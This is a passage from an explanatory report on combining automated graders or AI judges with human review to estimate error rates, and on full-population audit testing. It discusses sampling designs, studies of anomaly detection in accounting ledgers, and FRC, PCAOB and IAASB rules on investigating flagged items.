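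The theorem also covers monitoring if we count a harmless item as a correct answer. The limit then applies when the grader makes at least as many mistakes as there are bad items. The grader in the table is wrong about 1 percent of the time at the two lower base rates, so the limit applies there. At a 20 percent base rate it makes far fewer mistakes than there are bad items, so it can save 83 percent. The limit will usually apply to monitors that look for rare misbehaviour.

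More accurate judges can save more human labels. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, the maximum saving rises from half of the labels to three-quarters. In tests on general-knowledge questions and chatbot comparisons, Dorner and colleagues found possible savings below half in every case except when leading models judged a much weaker one. Savings rose slightly when judges reported probabilities instead of yes or no. Dorner and colleagues also prove that a judge can agree with the correct verdicts 99 percent of the time and still save no labels if its verdicts don't correlate with the correct ones.

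Some later results are more favourable. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) reports a relative efficiency (how much further labels go than under a baseline method) of about 2.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. With two weaker judges, the figures were 1.6 and 1.9. A figure above 2 need not contradict the theorem, which allows larger savings when the judge is stronger than the model it judges.

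### Choosing which items people read

The limit assumes that people check items uniformly at random. If bad items are rare, a company can save far more labels by having people read a larger share of the suspicious items than of the rest.

Suppose people can label 10,000 items in the million-item example. A uniform random sample would contain about one bad item, and the estimated total number of bad items would have a standard error of about 100, as large as the true number. If people instead label 2,300 flagged items and 7,700 unflagged ones, and weight the results by group size, the standard error falls to about 40. A uniform sample would need about six times as many labels to be as precise.

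Most of the labels go to the unflagged group, because it is so large that even a tiny share of bad items there matters. The estimate also varies a lot from sample to sample. More than nine times in ten, the 7,700 labeled unflagged items include no bad ones and the estimate is near 90. Otherwise, each bad item found among them adds about 129 to the estimate. The best split also depends on how many bad items each group contains, so the company has to guess those numbers in advance or use some labels on a pilot.

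Pinterest has used a finer version of this every day for more than a year to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Each item's chance of selection depends on its views multiplied by a risk score from the company's safety models. A small constant gives every item some chance, however safe it looks. Pinterest then divides each result by that item's chance of selection, so the risk score affects which items are sampled without biasing the estimate.

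Sampling by both views and risk score, rather than views alone, raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 in three policy areas. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, using the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46 percent. Raising the score to its fourth power, which concentrates the sample much more heavily on risky items, made the interval almost three times as wide as with the plain score. When they degraded the risk score, the interval widened by up to 63 percent but the estimate stayed correct on average, which is useful for a company whose classifiers get worse over time.

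When the outcome is common, a simpler design provides most of the benefit. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) sorted AI answers into ten groups by an automatic judge's score and sampled each group in proportion to its size. They tested this on human preferences between answers and on whether the evidence cited by 19 question-answering systems supported their answers. Without the score groups, the mean squared error was 7 to 62 percent higher on the preference data and up to three times as high for the question-answering systems. With the groups, the best possible linear correction, of the kind used in prediction-powered inference, reduced the error by only another 1 to 5 percent, because the groups had already used most of the information in the scores.

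Liu and colleagues also tried assigning more of the human labels to groups where the judge's confidence seemed low. Depending on the question-answering system, this cut the error by as much as 50 percent or raised it by as much as 72 percent. In the worst case, the judge's confidence in its highest-scoring answers was almost total, so the rule cut that group's human labels from 25 to 5, even though people had rejected 23 percent of those answers. A company could easily make the same mistake if it used a monitor's confidence to decide what people no longer need to check.

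### When the human labels are wrong

Human reviewers make mistakes too, so all of these methods estimate what the reviewers would have said if they had read everything. A purely human sample has the same problem. The correction cannot remove the reviewers' errors, and it may move the estimate away from the truth if the grader is more accurate than the reviewers.

Some disagreements between graders and human labels come from errors in the labels. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a recheck of 240 answers from HaluEval, a test of whether judges can spot made-up statements. Replacing 28 labels that the recheck found to be wrong raised GPT-6's score as a judge from 86.7 to 98.3 percent. The annotators belonged to the research team and the recheck was not a random audit, so the benchmark's overall error rate could be very different.

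People miss a larger share of bad items when those items are rare. Epping and Caplin studied this on a platform where people label medical images (*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, 2026). They kept the share of abnormal cells at 20 percent in the unlabelled images and varied it in the test images, which had known answers and were used to give labellers feedback. They recommend including more positives in the feedback, asking for probabilities instead of yes or no, and adjusting the answers afterwards. Reviewers of unflagged items probably need this help more than most, since they may read thousands of harmless items in a row.

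If a company knows the minimum share of bad items that its reviewers would recognise, it can adjust the limit on missed items by dividing it by that share, as Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show. For example, suppose reviewers check 1,000 unflagged items and find none bad. If they recognise at least 80 percent of bad items, the limit rises from nearly 3,000 to about 3,700.

Reviewers' false alarms can distort the estimate even more. Each item in that sample of 1,000 represents about 990 others, so wrongly marking one harmless item as bad adds about 990 to an estimate that should be about 100. Rechecking the few items marked as bad can catch these errors and takes little time.

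Pinterest takes similar precautions with the language model that labels its samples. Because false positives inflate the measured rate of rare violations, Dobi and colleagues treat a jump in that rate as suspect. The company labels the sample again and sends the violations that most affect the estimate to policy experts. Before using the model for a new policy, the company compares the model's labels with the majority decision of three human reviewers.

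In the study of company filings, an AI-assisted review changed 126 annotations across 68 of the first 200 passages. Each passage had several annotations, though, and many of the changes may not have affected the main question. Using an alternative set of corrected labels for 300 passages lowered Karasan's estimated share from 16.5 to 15.7 percent. This 0.8-point drop is smaller than the sampling error of 2.5 points either way.

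## Tests of full-population methods on accounting records

Researchers have tested full-population methods on ledgers, purchase records, a pension register and customer statements. In most of these studies, software scores every item and people check the highest-scoring ones, so the output is a list of suspicious items rather than an estimate of how many are wrong. Researchers need to know which items are wrong to judge such a list, but hardly any company has a ledger in which someone has found every error. They therefore plant errors, use errors that people have already corrected, or ask auditors to assess the flagged items.

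### Multidimensional Audit Data Selection

Multidimensional Audit Data Selection (MADS) is a framework for narrowing a full population down to a list that auditors have time to check. It came out of a research programme that brought together Rutgers Business School, the US and Canadian accountants' associations and eight large accounting firms. No, Lee, Huang and Li published it in 2019. In an earlier presentation, Dauksas and No (2016) explained that outlier detection often flags more items than auditors can investigate, and they proposed these steps:

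1. **Outlier detection.** Software examines the whole population and picks out the items that differ from the rest.
2. **Filters.** If there are too many outliers, auditors narrow them down with warning signs based on their knowledge of the industry, the type of transaction and past problems.
3. **Ranking.** Each remaining item gets a suspicion score from weighted warning signs, and auditors work down from the top as far as time and risk dictate.
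4. **Optional sample.** Auditors check some of the items that the first two steps discarded.

Wei, Cho and colleagues write in *Outlier Detection in Auditing* that the 2019 version scores items with weighted filters. The order of filtering and outlier detection affects which payments an audit misses. Starting with outlier detection misses payments that break a rule but otherwise look ordinary, while starting with filters misses strange payments that no rule covers.

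Only the fourth step can reveal what the other steps missed. It resembles the elusion tests that lawyers run on rejected documents, but Dauksas and No require it only when auditors need to assess how well the final model works.

Freiman, Kim and Vasarhelyi (2022), in *Full Population Testing*, applied MADS to changes in the account balances of a general ledger, the central record from which a company prepares its financial statements. They see it as an advantage that the method shows exactly which part of the population is "error-free with respect to the auditors' tests". An invented sale that breaks none of the auditors' rules is also error-free in this sense.

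Rozario and Issa (2020) applied this kind of ranking to suspected duplicate payments, working with the internal auditors of a US county and using weights chosen by experts. *Addressing the Exception Prioritization Problem in Continuous Auditing Systems With Thresholding* (Svanberg, Öhman and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 7 of the 6,980 suspected duplicates were real. Auditors who checked the 800 that the method ranked highest could expect to find four of the seven, while a random 800 would contain about one. These were real errors, but there were so few that finding one more or one fewer would change the catch rate by 14 percentage points.

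### Full testing against sampling on purchase data

The most direct comparison with sampling is *Examining the Effectiveness and Efficiency of Full Population Testing versus Traditional Sampling* (2025), by Huang, Cho and colleagues, including No, who had also worked on MADS with Huang. The study applied full-population testing to purchase transactions from public sources and compared the results with those of traditional sampling. The testing was substantive, meaning that it looked for misstatements in the recorded transactions themselves. Full-population testing was more effective and more efficient at identifying problematic transactions.

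The abstract gives no figures. It also does not define "problematic", which makes it hard to know how much the result means. Suppose a company has 10,000 purchases, and software flags the 200 in which the invoice price is well above the price on the order. If "problematic" means breaking that rule, the software finds all 200 and a random sample of 60 finds about one. The software would also find more than the sample under a useless rule, simply because it checks more invoices. If the rule were to flag every invoice number ending in 7, the software would find about 1,000 and a sample of 60 would find about six.

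The comparison is much more informative if someone identifies the problematic purchases independently, for example auditors who read the supporting documents without knowing what the software flagged. Researchers can then count both the problematic purchases the software missed and the sound ones it flagged. Such independent checks may be difficult with public data, because outside researchers usually can't ask the buyer for delivery notes or question the staff who approved a payment.

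Even so, the direction of the result is plausible. A ranking doesn't have to be very accurate to beat a random sample at finding rare problems, as the county's duplicate payments show.

Auditors also use samples to project the error in an account. Whether full testing makes this unnecessary depends on what the data contains. Software can compare every invoice with its order and add up the differences, which leaves nothing to project. But if the data contains only invoices and orders, testing every purchase can't show whether the goods arrived. Auditors would still have to take a sample and look for evidence of delivery.

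### Planted errors

Researchers who plant errors in accounting records know where they all are, so they can count how many a method misses. But the results depend heavily on how they make the errors.

Gronewald, Rombach and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly Detection in General Ledger Data*, created a year of accounts for a fictional garden-tool company, with 51,076 transactions and 573 anomalies, to test whether machine learning could cut the false alarms from four common audit rules. The rules select the 1,000 largest amounts, cash payments above €1,500, late entries, and entries at unusual times. The researchers based the anomalies on the same rules. For example, they changed the account and the user on 20 of the 1,000 largest transactions, which the first rule catches by design. One of the tested methods has a further advantage because it uses the rules' results as an input. An experiment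 like this can show whether a model shortens the rules' lists, but it provides little evidence about errors that the rules would miss.

A later study avoids much of this problem. Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, planted five types of anomaly in four real companies' ledgers, which each had between 3,461 and 279,975 postings. In the main tests, they altered 1.5 percent of the postings. They gave some an extreme amount or payment period, and others an account that appeared nowhere else in the ledger or an unusual pair of accounts. Nine detectors ranked the postings without labels showing which ones had been altered. Auditors can follow up only some of what software flags, and international guidance accepts this, so the researchers looked at the first 100 postings in each ranking.

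On the largest ledger, the first 100 postings listed by each of three detectors included an average of 98 planted anomalies, a precision of 98 percent. At least 95.8 of the 98 were of one type, postings to an account that nobody had used before. These were easy to detect because the data format gave every account its own column. The ledger contained 4,200 planted anomalies, so each list caught only about 2 percent of them.

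Another detector, which measures how far each posting is from its nearest neighbours, found only 34 anomalies, but they were of at least two types. Gronewald and colleagues propose a score that counts each type only up to an equal share of the budget, here 20 postings. On this score, the three leading detectors get at most 22.6 out of 100, and the nearest-neighbour detector gets at least 28.4. On three of the four ledgers, the detector that found the most anomalies did not have the best score. Equal shares are a convention, however, and an auditor who mainly suspects payments through newly invented accounts might well prefer the list with 98 anomalies.

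The same researchers used a synthetic ledger of 102,429 entries with eight kinds of anomaly, two of which had no connection to any audit rule. In one of those two, an entry that settles a transaction refers to an unrelated transaction. The detector with the most hits in its first 1,000 entries ranked its first example of this error 4,641st, and a model trained on the labels found none in its first 1,000. These models processed each row separately, but the error is visible only by comparing the entry with the transaction it refers to. When the researchers made that comparison, all 20 examples appeared in the first 1,000 entries.

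When one model learned from a simulated auditor's verdicts after each batch of 25 entries, the number of anomalous entries it found in 100 reviews rose from 40 to 68.3, but the number of kinds of anomaly it found rose only from 2.7 to 3.0 out of eight. Combining rules with rankings looked more promising. Only 2.5 percent of the entries selected by the weekend and out-of-hours rule were anomalous. Among the 100 of those entries that the best detector ranked highest, 23 percent were.

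Wei and colleagues took 37,869 entries from a case study of a university hotel and added errors that were supposed to get past auditors' rules. The added entries had normal-looking values in unusual combinations. A method that searches for rare combinations of categories did well. In its weakest result, 65 of the 100 combinations it listed were planted errors, when all 100 could have been. But the researchers had made the errors by breaking up the usual combinations, so this test also favours the grader.

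### Outliers in real ledgers

Wei and colleagues also worked with an audit team on a real company's 521,283 journal entries, which the auditors had already scored with their weighted filters. They chose six categories, with 121,178 entries, where the filters had rated most entries low-risk. The researchers' software then looked for odd entries, accounts with extreme balances, and rare combinations of account, document type and user. The auditors rated the results that remained after amounts below $10,000 were removed and the length of the lists was limited.

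| | Items rated | Medium or high risk | Higher risk than under the filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 41 | 7 | 0 |
| Accounts | 50 | 41 | 5 |
| Combinations | 43 | 30 | 29 |

The auditors learned nothing new from the method about individual entries, which are what most full-population tests examine. Wei and colleagues suspect that this was because the auditors couldn't see why the software had picked those entries and so relied on what they already knew. The results for combinations are more encouraging, but a higher risk rating doesn't establish an error, and the study reports no misstatements. The auditors also knew that software had selected the items, and we can't tell how much this influenced them without ratings of random items for comparison.

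In *Application of Outlier Detection Methods in Audit Analytics*, Fulcer, Gu and colleagues addressed a different problem, which is that detectors flag different items as unusual. They asked auditors to name some obvious outliers and kept only the detectors that ranked enough of these near the top. Then they removed the obvious outliers and ran the chosen detectors again to look for less obvious ones.

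The auditors named 48 obvious outliers in one company's revenue records, and the researchers tried 265 combinations of method and settings. The best combination put 21 of the 48 in its first 100 items, while every version of one popular method found none. An auditor who picks a detector without a check like this could easily end up with a useless one. However, Fulcer and colleagues acknowledge that detectors chosen for agreeing with auditors may be less likely to find problems that auditors haven't thought of.

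During a live audit, auditors then tested 40 transactions that the method had flagged. They found one with no supporting documents and four with no matching payment. After two weeks of follow-up, the first still had no documents, and one of the four was still unpaid. The auditors considered the undocumented transaction an important and unusual finding. Nobody had planted errors in the records, but the auditors did not also test 40 random transactions, so the study can't show how much the ranking helped.

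### Ranking known errors in a pension register

Svanberg and colleagues had data on thousands of real errors, which most ledger studies lack. Their data came from a Swedish agency that manages pensions for government employees and keeps a register of their jobs. Employers sometimes fail to report that a job has ended, or report an ending that didn't happen, and someone corrects the register later. Of the 131,039 people in the data, 6,538 (5 percent) had such a correction. The researchers trained a model to predict which records had needed correcting and tested it on records not used in training.

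The model estimates the probability that each record is wrong and flags records whose probability is above a threshold that auditors choose. The table shows four thresholds. The study gives the numbers of records for the 50 percent threshold, and those for the other three are calculated from the published precision and catch rates.

| Threshold | Records flagged | Precision | Catch rate | Known errors flagged | Known errors in a random sample of the same size |
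|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17,600 | 26% | 70% | 4,600 | 880 |
| 20% | 9,300 | 36% | 51% | 3,300 | 460 |
| 30% | 3,600 | 53% | 29% | 1,900 | 180 |
| 50% | 1,612 | 73% | 18% | 1,177 | 80 |

At the highest threshold, the list contains about 15 times as many known errors as a random sample of the same size would, but it misses 82 percent of all known errors. Catching 70 percent of them requires checking 17,600 records, nearly three-quarters of which appear to be correct.

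The corrections cover only errors that somebody noticed, which Svanberg and colleagues expect are a small part of the total. Some of the false alarms may therefore be real errors, which would make the true precision higher than the table shows. The reported catch rate could be too high, because a kind of error that nobody notices counts as correct in both the training and test data.

When rules produce weighted suspicion scores, auditors can cut off the ranked list wherever they like, as the audit team in the study by Wei and colleagues did at the top quarter. Svanberg and colleagues argue that rules give auditors less control over the number of flags than a trained model does, but this is true only of simple yes-or-no rules. The trained model's advantage is that it learns the weights from past errors, so it works only where there are enough of them. Svanberg and colleagues recommend at least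 1,000 labelled errors and an error rate above 1 percent. They estimate that fewer than 1 in 10,000 transactions are fraudulent, which is too few to train an effective model.

### AI that reads customer statements

Most full-population tests need data that is already in tables. Vasudevan and Natarajan's *Automated Population-Level Audit Assurance via AI-Based Document Intelligence* (2026) uses AI to extend these tests to PDF credit card statements. Their system learned from 20 example statements to find the balance, minimum payment and due date, which it then compared with the company's internal records. They ran it on 500 statements from one issuer, most with similar layouts. It flagged six discrepancies, and auditors confirmed all six.

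The researchers checked the AI's reading by hand on only 20 statements. Even if it read all 20 correctly, it could still have made mistakes in up to 14 percent of statements. The lack of false alarms is better evidence of accuracy. If the AI misread a balance, the wrong number would almost never match the internal record, so the system would flag it. The system flagged six discrepancies across all 500 statements, and all six were real, which suggests that the AI misread very little.

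Most of the errors the grader could miss are ones it does not test for. It would pass a statement with a wrong interest charge if the other three details were right. It would also pass a wrong balance if the company's own records showed the same figure. A different layout or a poor scan might cause more misreadings, and the pilot did not test scanned documents separately.

Vasudevan and Natarajan estimate that the system would cut the annual cost of testing from $127,500 to about $5,000. For the higher figure, they assume that three auditors each spend 15 minutes on every one of 500 statements a quarter. The lower figure leaves out the time needed to investigate discrepancies. If the system tested 100,000 statements a year and found discrepancies at the pilot's rate, auditors would have 1,200 to investigate. If one auditor spent 15 minutes on each, this would add about $25,500. The total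 would then be about six times the $5,000 estimate, but still far below the cost of the manual checks.

### Which studies measured misses

The studies with the most realistic data tend to say the least about what the software missed.

| Study | How the researchers knew what was wrong | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Gronewald and colleagues, client ledgers | They planted the errors | Counted, for planted errors |
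| Wei and colleagues, hotel ledger | They planted the errors | Counted, for planted errors |
| Svanberg and colleagues | Past corrections | Counted, for errors already found |
| Wei and colleagues, company ledger | Auditors rated the flagged items | Not measured |
| Fulcer and colleagues, live audit | Auditors tested the flagged items | Not measured |
| Vasudevan and Natarajan | Auditors checked the flags and 20 statements | Hardly measured |

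Auditors can estimate an upper limit on the number of errors a method misses by checking a random sample of the items it didn't flag, as in the fourth step of MADS. Fulcer and colleagues consider it impractical to measure misses because nobody can examine every unflagged item in a large ledger, but a sample is enough to set this limit. If auditors checked 300 unflagged entries in the six categories that Wei and colleagues studied and found no errors, they could conclude with 95 percent confidence that at most about 1,200 of the roughly 121,000 entries were wrong. To lower that limit to 100, they would have to check about 3,600 entries and find no errors. The auditors in that study rated 134 items in all.

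## What auditors do with the items their software flags

Auditors who test every transaction often get more flags than they can follow up, especially the first time they run a test on a company's records. Respondents to an FRC review of audit technology said many auditors struggled with this. Most respondents blamed badly set-up tests and thought the number of flags was manageable once auditors understood the settings. The FRC responded with non-binding guidance, *Addressing Exceptions in the use of Audit Data Analytics* (2023), which draws on cases its inspectors had seen in audits.

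### The gift-card example

The guidance works through a test of revenue. Companies record every transaction in at least two accounts, so a sale appears as a credit to revenue and a debit to another account, usually cash if the customer has paid or debtors if the customer still owes the money. The auditor uses software to check every credit to revenue for a matching debit to cash or debtors. The auditor has already tested those two balances, so a match is some evidence that the sale was real.

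The software then flags a large number of sales, many of them purchases made with gift cards. When a shop sells a gift card, it records a debt because it owes the holder goods. When the holder spends the card, the shop records a sale and reduces that debt. The matching debit is therefore in the gift-card account, which is not among the test's expected debits. Gift cards may well be a normal way to pay at this company, so the FRC sees little value in investigating every such sale. The auditor can reasonably add the gift-card account to the expected debits and run the test again.

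Suppose a retailer made a million sales. Customers used gift cards for 30,000 of them, and another 400 had some other unexpected debit. The first run flags all 30,400, which would take one auditor about four years to check at 15 minutes each. The second run flags only the 400 sales with other unexpected debits.

However, the new version of the test also passes any false entry in the gift-card account. A manager could inflate revenue by recording unused cards as spent. The first version would have flagged those entries, though among 30,000 genuine ones. The FRC notes that the auditor may now need evidence about the gift-card balance too. Without it, the auditor is relying on an untested account to shorten the list.

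In the FRC's terms, all 30,400 sales are outliers, results that do not match the auditor's initial expectation. An outlier becomes an exception only after the auditor has ruled out faults in the test and the data. The 400 sales left after the second run may be exceptions, and the auditor still has to find out whether the accounts are wrong. Some could be unusual but genuine, such as a sale to a supplier who paid by cancelling part of what the retailer owed them.

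### When an auditor may change the test

The FRC defends changing a test after seeing its results, even though this looks suspicious. It compares the practice to an older technique, the analytical procedure, in which an auditor predicts a figure and compares the prediction with the accounts. For example, an auditor might predict a hotel's revenue from its number of rooms and average price. The first prediction is often too rough to reveal a misstatement, so the auditor improves it while learning more about the business.

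The FRC lists three reasons for changing a test that are not generally appropriate:

- **To reduce the work.** An auditor without enough time to deal with the outliers should revise the audit plan to get more time and staff.
- **To get the same number of outliers as last year.** Earlier audits can help an auditor decide what to expect, but the decision should rest mainly on how the company works now.
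- **To reduce the number of exceptions when the data is known to be poor.** The auditor should deal with the data before running the test.

Good practice is to analyse the outliers, discuss them with the company's managers, and look again at the underlying data if the auditor did not fully understand it beforehand. Any change should be based on something the auditor has learned about the company. In the gift-card example, the change saves a great deal of work, but the auditor makes it because customers really do pay with gift cards.

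It can be hard for a reviewer to tell whether an auditor had a good reason for changing a test's settings. An auditor who looked into the gift-card sales and one who only wanted to get rid of 30,000 flags could end up with the same settings and the same list. To tell them apart, the reviewer needs a record of each change and the reason for it, but auditors disagree on whether they have to keep one. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the standards on which the UK, Australia and many other countries base their own. Its *Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* (2025) includes the question of whether auditors must document every set of refinements or only the final settings. If the final settings are enough, an auditor could run a test ten times until the list was short and document only the tenth run.

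The managers an auditor talks to may be responsible for the misstatement, and under US standards their answers are not enough evidence by themselves. If managers say the outliers are gift-card sales, the auditor should check some of those sales, or at least check that the company's gift-card records add up to a similar amount.

Auditors need a different response when the data is poor. The FRC suggests that if a company changed its accounting system during the year and some months' records are unreliable, auditors might use the software only on the months with reliable records. They would then need other evidence for the rest. Auditors can also clean the data before testing it, but the FRC warns against cleaning so much that the test no longer serves its purpose. For example, deleting repeated lines from a payments file makes it useless for finding duplicate payments.

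The guidance covers rules that people can read. Its definition of audit data analytics excludes tools that use AI or machine learning, which would be harder to correct in this way. A trained model that flagged the gift-card sales would have no list of expected accounts to edit. The auditor could retrain it or raise the score at which it flags an item, but a higher threshold removes the lowest-scoring flagged items whether or not anyone understands why they scored low. The IAASB has not yet decided whether auditors must always understand how a tool reaches its results, or whether judging how useful the results are is sometimes enough.

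### Too many exceptions to check one by one

Even a well-designed test can leave auditors with a long list of exceptions. The FRC lets them test a sample of the exceptions instead of all of them, following their firm's method and the sampling standard. If the exceptions vary, auditors should consider dividing them into groups of similar items first. They might separate large amounts from small ones, or group all the exceptions from a day when something unusual happened.

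The FRC adds that the untested items in any one line of the accounts should not together exceed materiality. Suppose materiality is £500,000 and an auditor has three groups of revenue exceptions worth £200,000 each. Each group is below materiality, but together they total £600,000, so the auditor shouldn't leave all three untested.

Auditors also need evidence for the items that the software did not flag. According to the FRC, they can generally rely on tests from elsewhere in the audit. In the gift-card example, the tests of cash and debtors support the sales that matched. If no such tests exist, the auditor has to design some. Refining the software's test does not provide this evidence, because the auditor refines it by studying flagged items and so learns little about what it misses.

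An auditor whose software flags a very large number of items might prefer to abandon it and draw an ordinary sample from the whole population. Some regulators objected that two notes in the IAASB's non-binding answers to common questions about exceptions seemed to allow this. They said auditors cannot "unsee" what they have seen, and worried that auditors would ignore a huge number of outliers whenever sampling was quicker.

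A random sample of 60 from the retailer's million sales has only about a 2 percent chance of including any of the 400 exceptions, which supports the regulators' position. In practice, an auditor who goes back to a sample leaves the exceptions unexamined. Ignoring the flags does no harm if the test was so badly designed that they mean nothing, but the auditor has to establish this first.

The regulators' position gives auditors a reason not to run the software. An auditor who runs it has to account for all 400 flags, while one who only tests a sample of 60 sales has none to explain. The first auditor knows more about the company but takes on more work and more risk of criticism.

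Inspectors have also found more basic faults. The IAASB reports that auditors do not consistently consider whether the data going into a tool is reliable and relevant, whether the tool works as designed, or whether its output serves the purpose of the test.

### The US rules on flagged items

In the United States, the PCAOB has written binding rules on some of these questions. It began its research in 2017, proposed changes to its standards in June 2023 and adopted them a year later. According to the SEC notice on the changes, the earlier standards told auditors how to evaluate a sample but not what to do about items flagged in tests of specific items or of every item. Inspectors had found auditors breaking the existing standards when they evaluated flagged items and data from the company.

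The new rules apply to audits of financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, according to the PCAOB. For a company that uses the calendar year, the first such audit covers 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how the rules work in practice. The rules do not require auditors to use software.

The rules on flagged items apply to tests of details, which examine individual items in an account, for example by checking the date, amount or terms of a transaction. When such a test identifies items for further investigation, the auditor should determine whether they indicate, individually or together, misstatements or weaknesses in the company's internal controls. For example, two hundred invoices dated a day too early might each be trivial, but together they could move a material amount of revenue into the wrong year or show that a control meant to prevent early invoicing does not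 work.

Under the rules, an auditor who has tested only specific items, such as all sales above a certain amount, should also decide whether there is a reasonable possibility that the remaining items in the account contain a material misstatement. If there is, the auditor has to test for it.

An auditor may use one procedure for several purposes but must achieve each of them. For example, software that analyses a company's purchases could show how much money goes to new suppliers, which helps the auditor decide where the risks are. The same software could match every purchase order to an invoice and a payment, which tests whether the recorded expenses are real. The supplier analysis does not count as evidence that the expenses are real.

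The PCAOB had also proposed to explain tests of details by contrasting them with analytical procedures. Some commenters, mostly firms, asked it to leave the comparison out, and it did. The difference matters because an auditor cannot rely on analytical procedures alone for a significant risk of material misstatement. Some software combines the two, for example by predicting the amount of every sale and comparing the total of its predictions with the recorded total. Some commenters therefore wanted the PCAOB to focus more on the quality of the evidence than on the category. The PCAOB nevertheless kept the two categories. In its research, it had not found an analytical procedure sufficient by itself for a significant risk, and no commenter supplied one.

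### What firms asked, and what the PCAOB answered

The PCAOB received 21 letters about its proposal. Several asked questions that anyone running a full-population test would want answered.

| Question | Answer in the final rules |
|---|---|
| May auditors sample the flagged items, or must they test them all? | No fixed method. The auditor must gather enough evidence to meet the aim of the test. |
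| If a test of every item flags nothing, is that enough evidence? | No general answer. Other tests may be necessary. |
| What must auditors do about unflagged items? | After testing specific items, they must consider whether the rest could contain a material misstatement. |
| What if the auditor changes the analysis after running it? | No specific rule. |

On sampling flagged items, the PCAOB said it could not practically prescribe procedures for so many possible situations. In its example, customers' payments differ from their invoices because exchange rates have moved. If the contracts allow for this and the company has accounted for it correctly, the auditor may be able to deal with those differences as a group. Grouping may be inappropriate if the flagged items are unrelated. This is close to the FRC's advice to divide exceptions into similar groups before sampling.

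The question about clean results matters more to the case against sampling, because an auditor who tests every item and finds nothing wrong may still need to draw a sample. In the SEC notice, the PCAOB gives the example of an auditor who compares the quantity on every invoice with the shipping records and finds no differences. The auditor might still need to examine a sample of information that the company received from outside, such as customers' orders and cash receipts.

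The company produces both the invoices and the shipping records, so a dishonest manager could fake them. The auditor also needs to know whether customers ordered the goods and paid for them.

Treating clean results as always sufficient would also favour weak tests, since the easiest way to get a clean result is to run a test that hardly anything can fail. But a rule that they are never sufficient would be too strict, because the auditor may already have strong evidence from other work. The PCAOB seems right to have declined to set either rule, though firms must then find out from inspectors whether their judgement was acceptable. KPMG (2024) raised this problem in a letter to the SEC and asked for a way to get answers before inspections. KPMG also found the wording unclear on whether an "item" is a whole transaction or one characteristic of it, which affects whether a procedure counts as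 a test of details.

The last question in the table is almost exactly the gift-card situation. Two commenters asked how the rules apply when an auditor changes the analysis after finishing it. US auditors must still gather enough evidence and document their work, but the amendments contain no list like the FRC's of good and bad reasons for the change.

The PCAOB acknowledged that its rules could discourage some auditors from using software, since an auditor may go back to other methods if investigating the flags costs too much. It was not very worried, because it expected auditors to give up mainly tests that added little evidence. This is plausible for auditors who had been ignoring their flags, but less convincing for an auditor who would have investigated the most serious ones and now runs no test at all.

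### Checking the data that the company supplies

Comparing two files is a weak test if someone has altered one to match the other. Investor advisers to the PCAOB were concerned that auditors relied too much on information from the companies they audit.

The most disputed part of the amendments, paragraph .10A of the standard on audit evidence, deals with information that a company receives from outside and passes to its auditor in electronic form. Examples are bank statements, customers' orders and shipping information from carriers. The paragraph has two parts:

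- **Understanding.** The auditor finds out where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it, including any changes the company made.
- **Testing.** The auditor either tests whether the company has modified the information, and what effect any changes have, or tests the company's controls over it.

The auditor can test for modifications by comparing the company's version with what the company originally received, or with information obtained directly from the outside source. Converting dates from European to American format usually does not make a record less reliable, but deleting orders or changing the amounts does.

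KPMG objected that the paragraph seemed to presume a risk of modification even when the auditor had found no sign of it. Companies often receive information electronically and keep no separate original, so the auditor may have nothing to compare it with and would then have to test the company's controls. But a company that had never identified modification as a risk would probably have no controls designed to prevent it. KPMG feared that some auditors would be unable to comply and would have to report a scope limitation, meaning that they could not get the evidence they needed. It asked the SEC to delay the rules.

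The SEC approved them in August 2024 without postponing them, but encouraged the PCAOB to issue guidance. A year later, the Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), which represents US firms that audit public companies, was still asking for more time. Its *Letter to the PCAOB Requesting Deferral of the Effective Date* (2025) argued that paragraph .10A was not clear enough for auditors to implement successfully.

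The PCAOB kept the date but relaxed enforcement. Under its *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025), an auditor may not need to do the separate testing. The auditor must consider the risk of material misstatement, the information's importance to the audit, and the results of other procedures, including the work done to understand the source. If the auditor then concludes that there is "no more than a remote possibility" that modifications have made the information unreliable, inspectors will not treat the missing test as a breach. PCAOB staff (2025) followed with worked examples on October 1, 2025.

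The wording of paragraph .10A did not change, and auditors still have to understand where the information came from. The policy statement largely resolves KPMG's complaint that the rule presumed a risk in every case. Its approach seems sensible for information such as a bank feed that enters the accounting system automatically and that no employee can edit. But an auditor might call modification a remote possibility because the records look normal. Anyone who alters records to deceive an auditor will try to make them look normal, and a full-population test that finds no mismatches could make the auditor more confident in the altered records.

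### The international proposals

On August 5, 2026, the IAASB (2026) proposed changes to its standards on responding to risks (ISA 330), audit evidence (ISA 500) and analytical procedures (ISA 520). It is inviting comments until December 15, 2026 (IAASB, *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework*, consultation page) and aims to finalize the changes in late 2027 (IAASB, *Summary Work Plan 2024-2027*, 2026). They would apply to financial years starting from about the middle of 2029, given the proposed gap of about 18 months after approval.

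The Australian standard-setter, the AUASB, summarises the main changes for local auditors in *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026). The proposed ISA 500 would require auditors to evaluate whether information is relevant and reliable, where they now only have to consider it. Depending on the circumstances, this could mean looking at its accuracy, completeness, authenticity, credibility and freedom from bias. Auditors would have to either test the controls that make the information reliable or perform other procedures, but they would not have to consider whether every document is authentic.

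The proposed ISA 520 would limit how far auditors can widen their tolerance to get fewer flags. When auditors use predictions as evidence that an amount is right, they would have to set a threshold and investigate any larger difference between the prediction and the recorded amount. The threshold could not exceed performance materiality, an amount that auditors set below overall materiality to leave room for errors they have not found. For example, suppose an auditor predicts the revenue of each of a retailer's shops and performance materiality is £300,000. The auditor would have to investigate a difference of £400,000 at one shop, however many other shops the software flagged.

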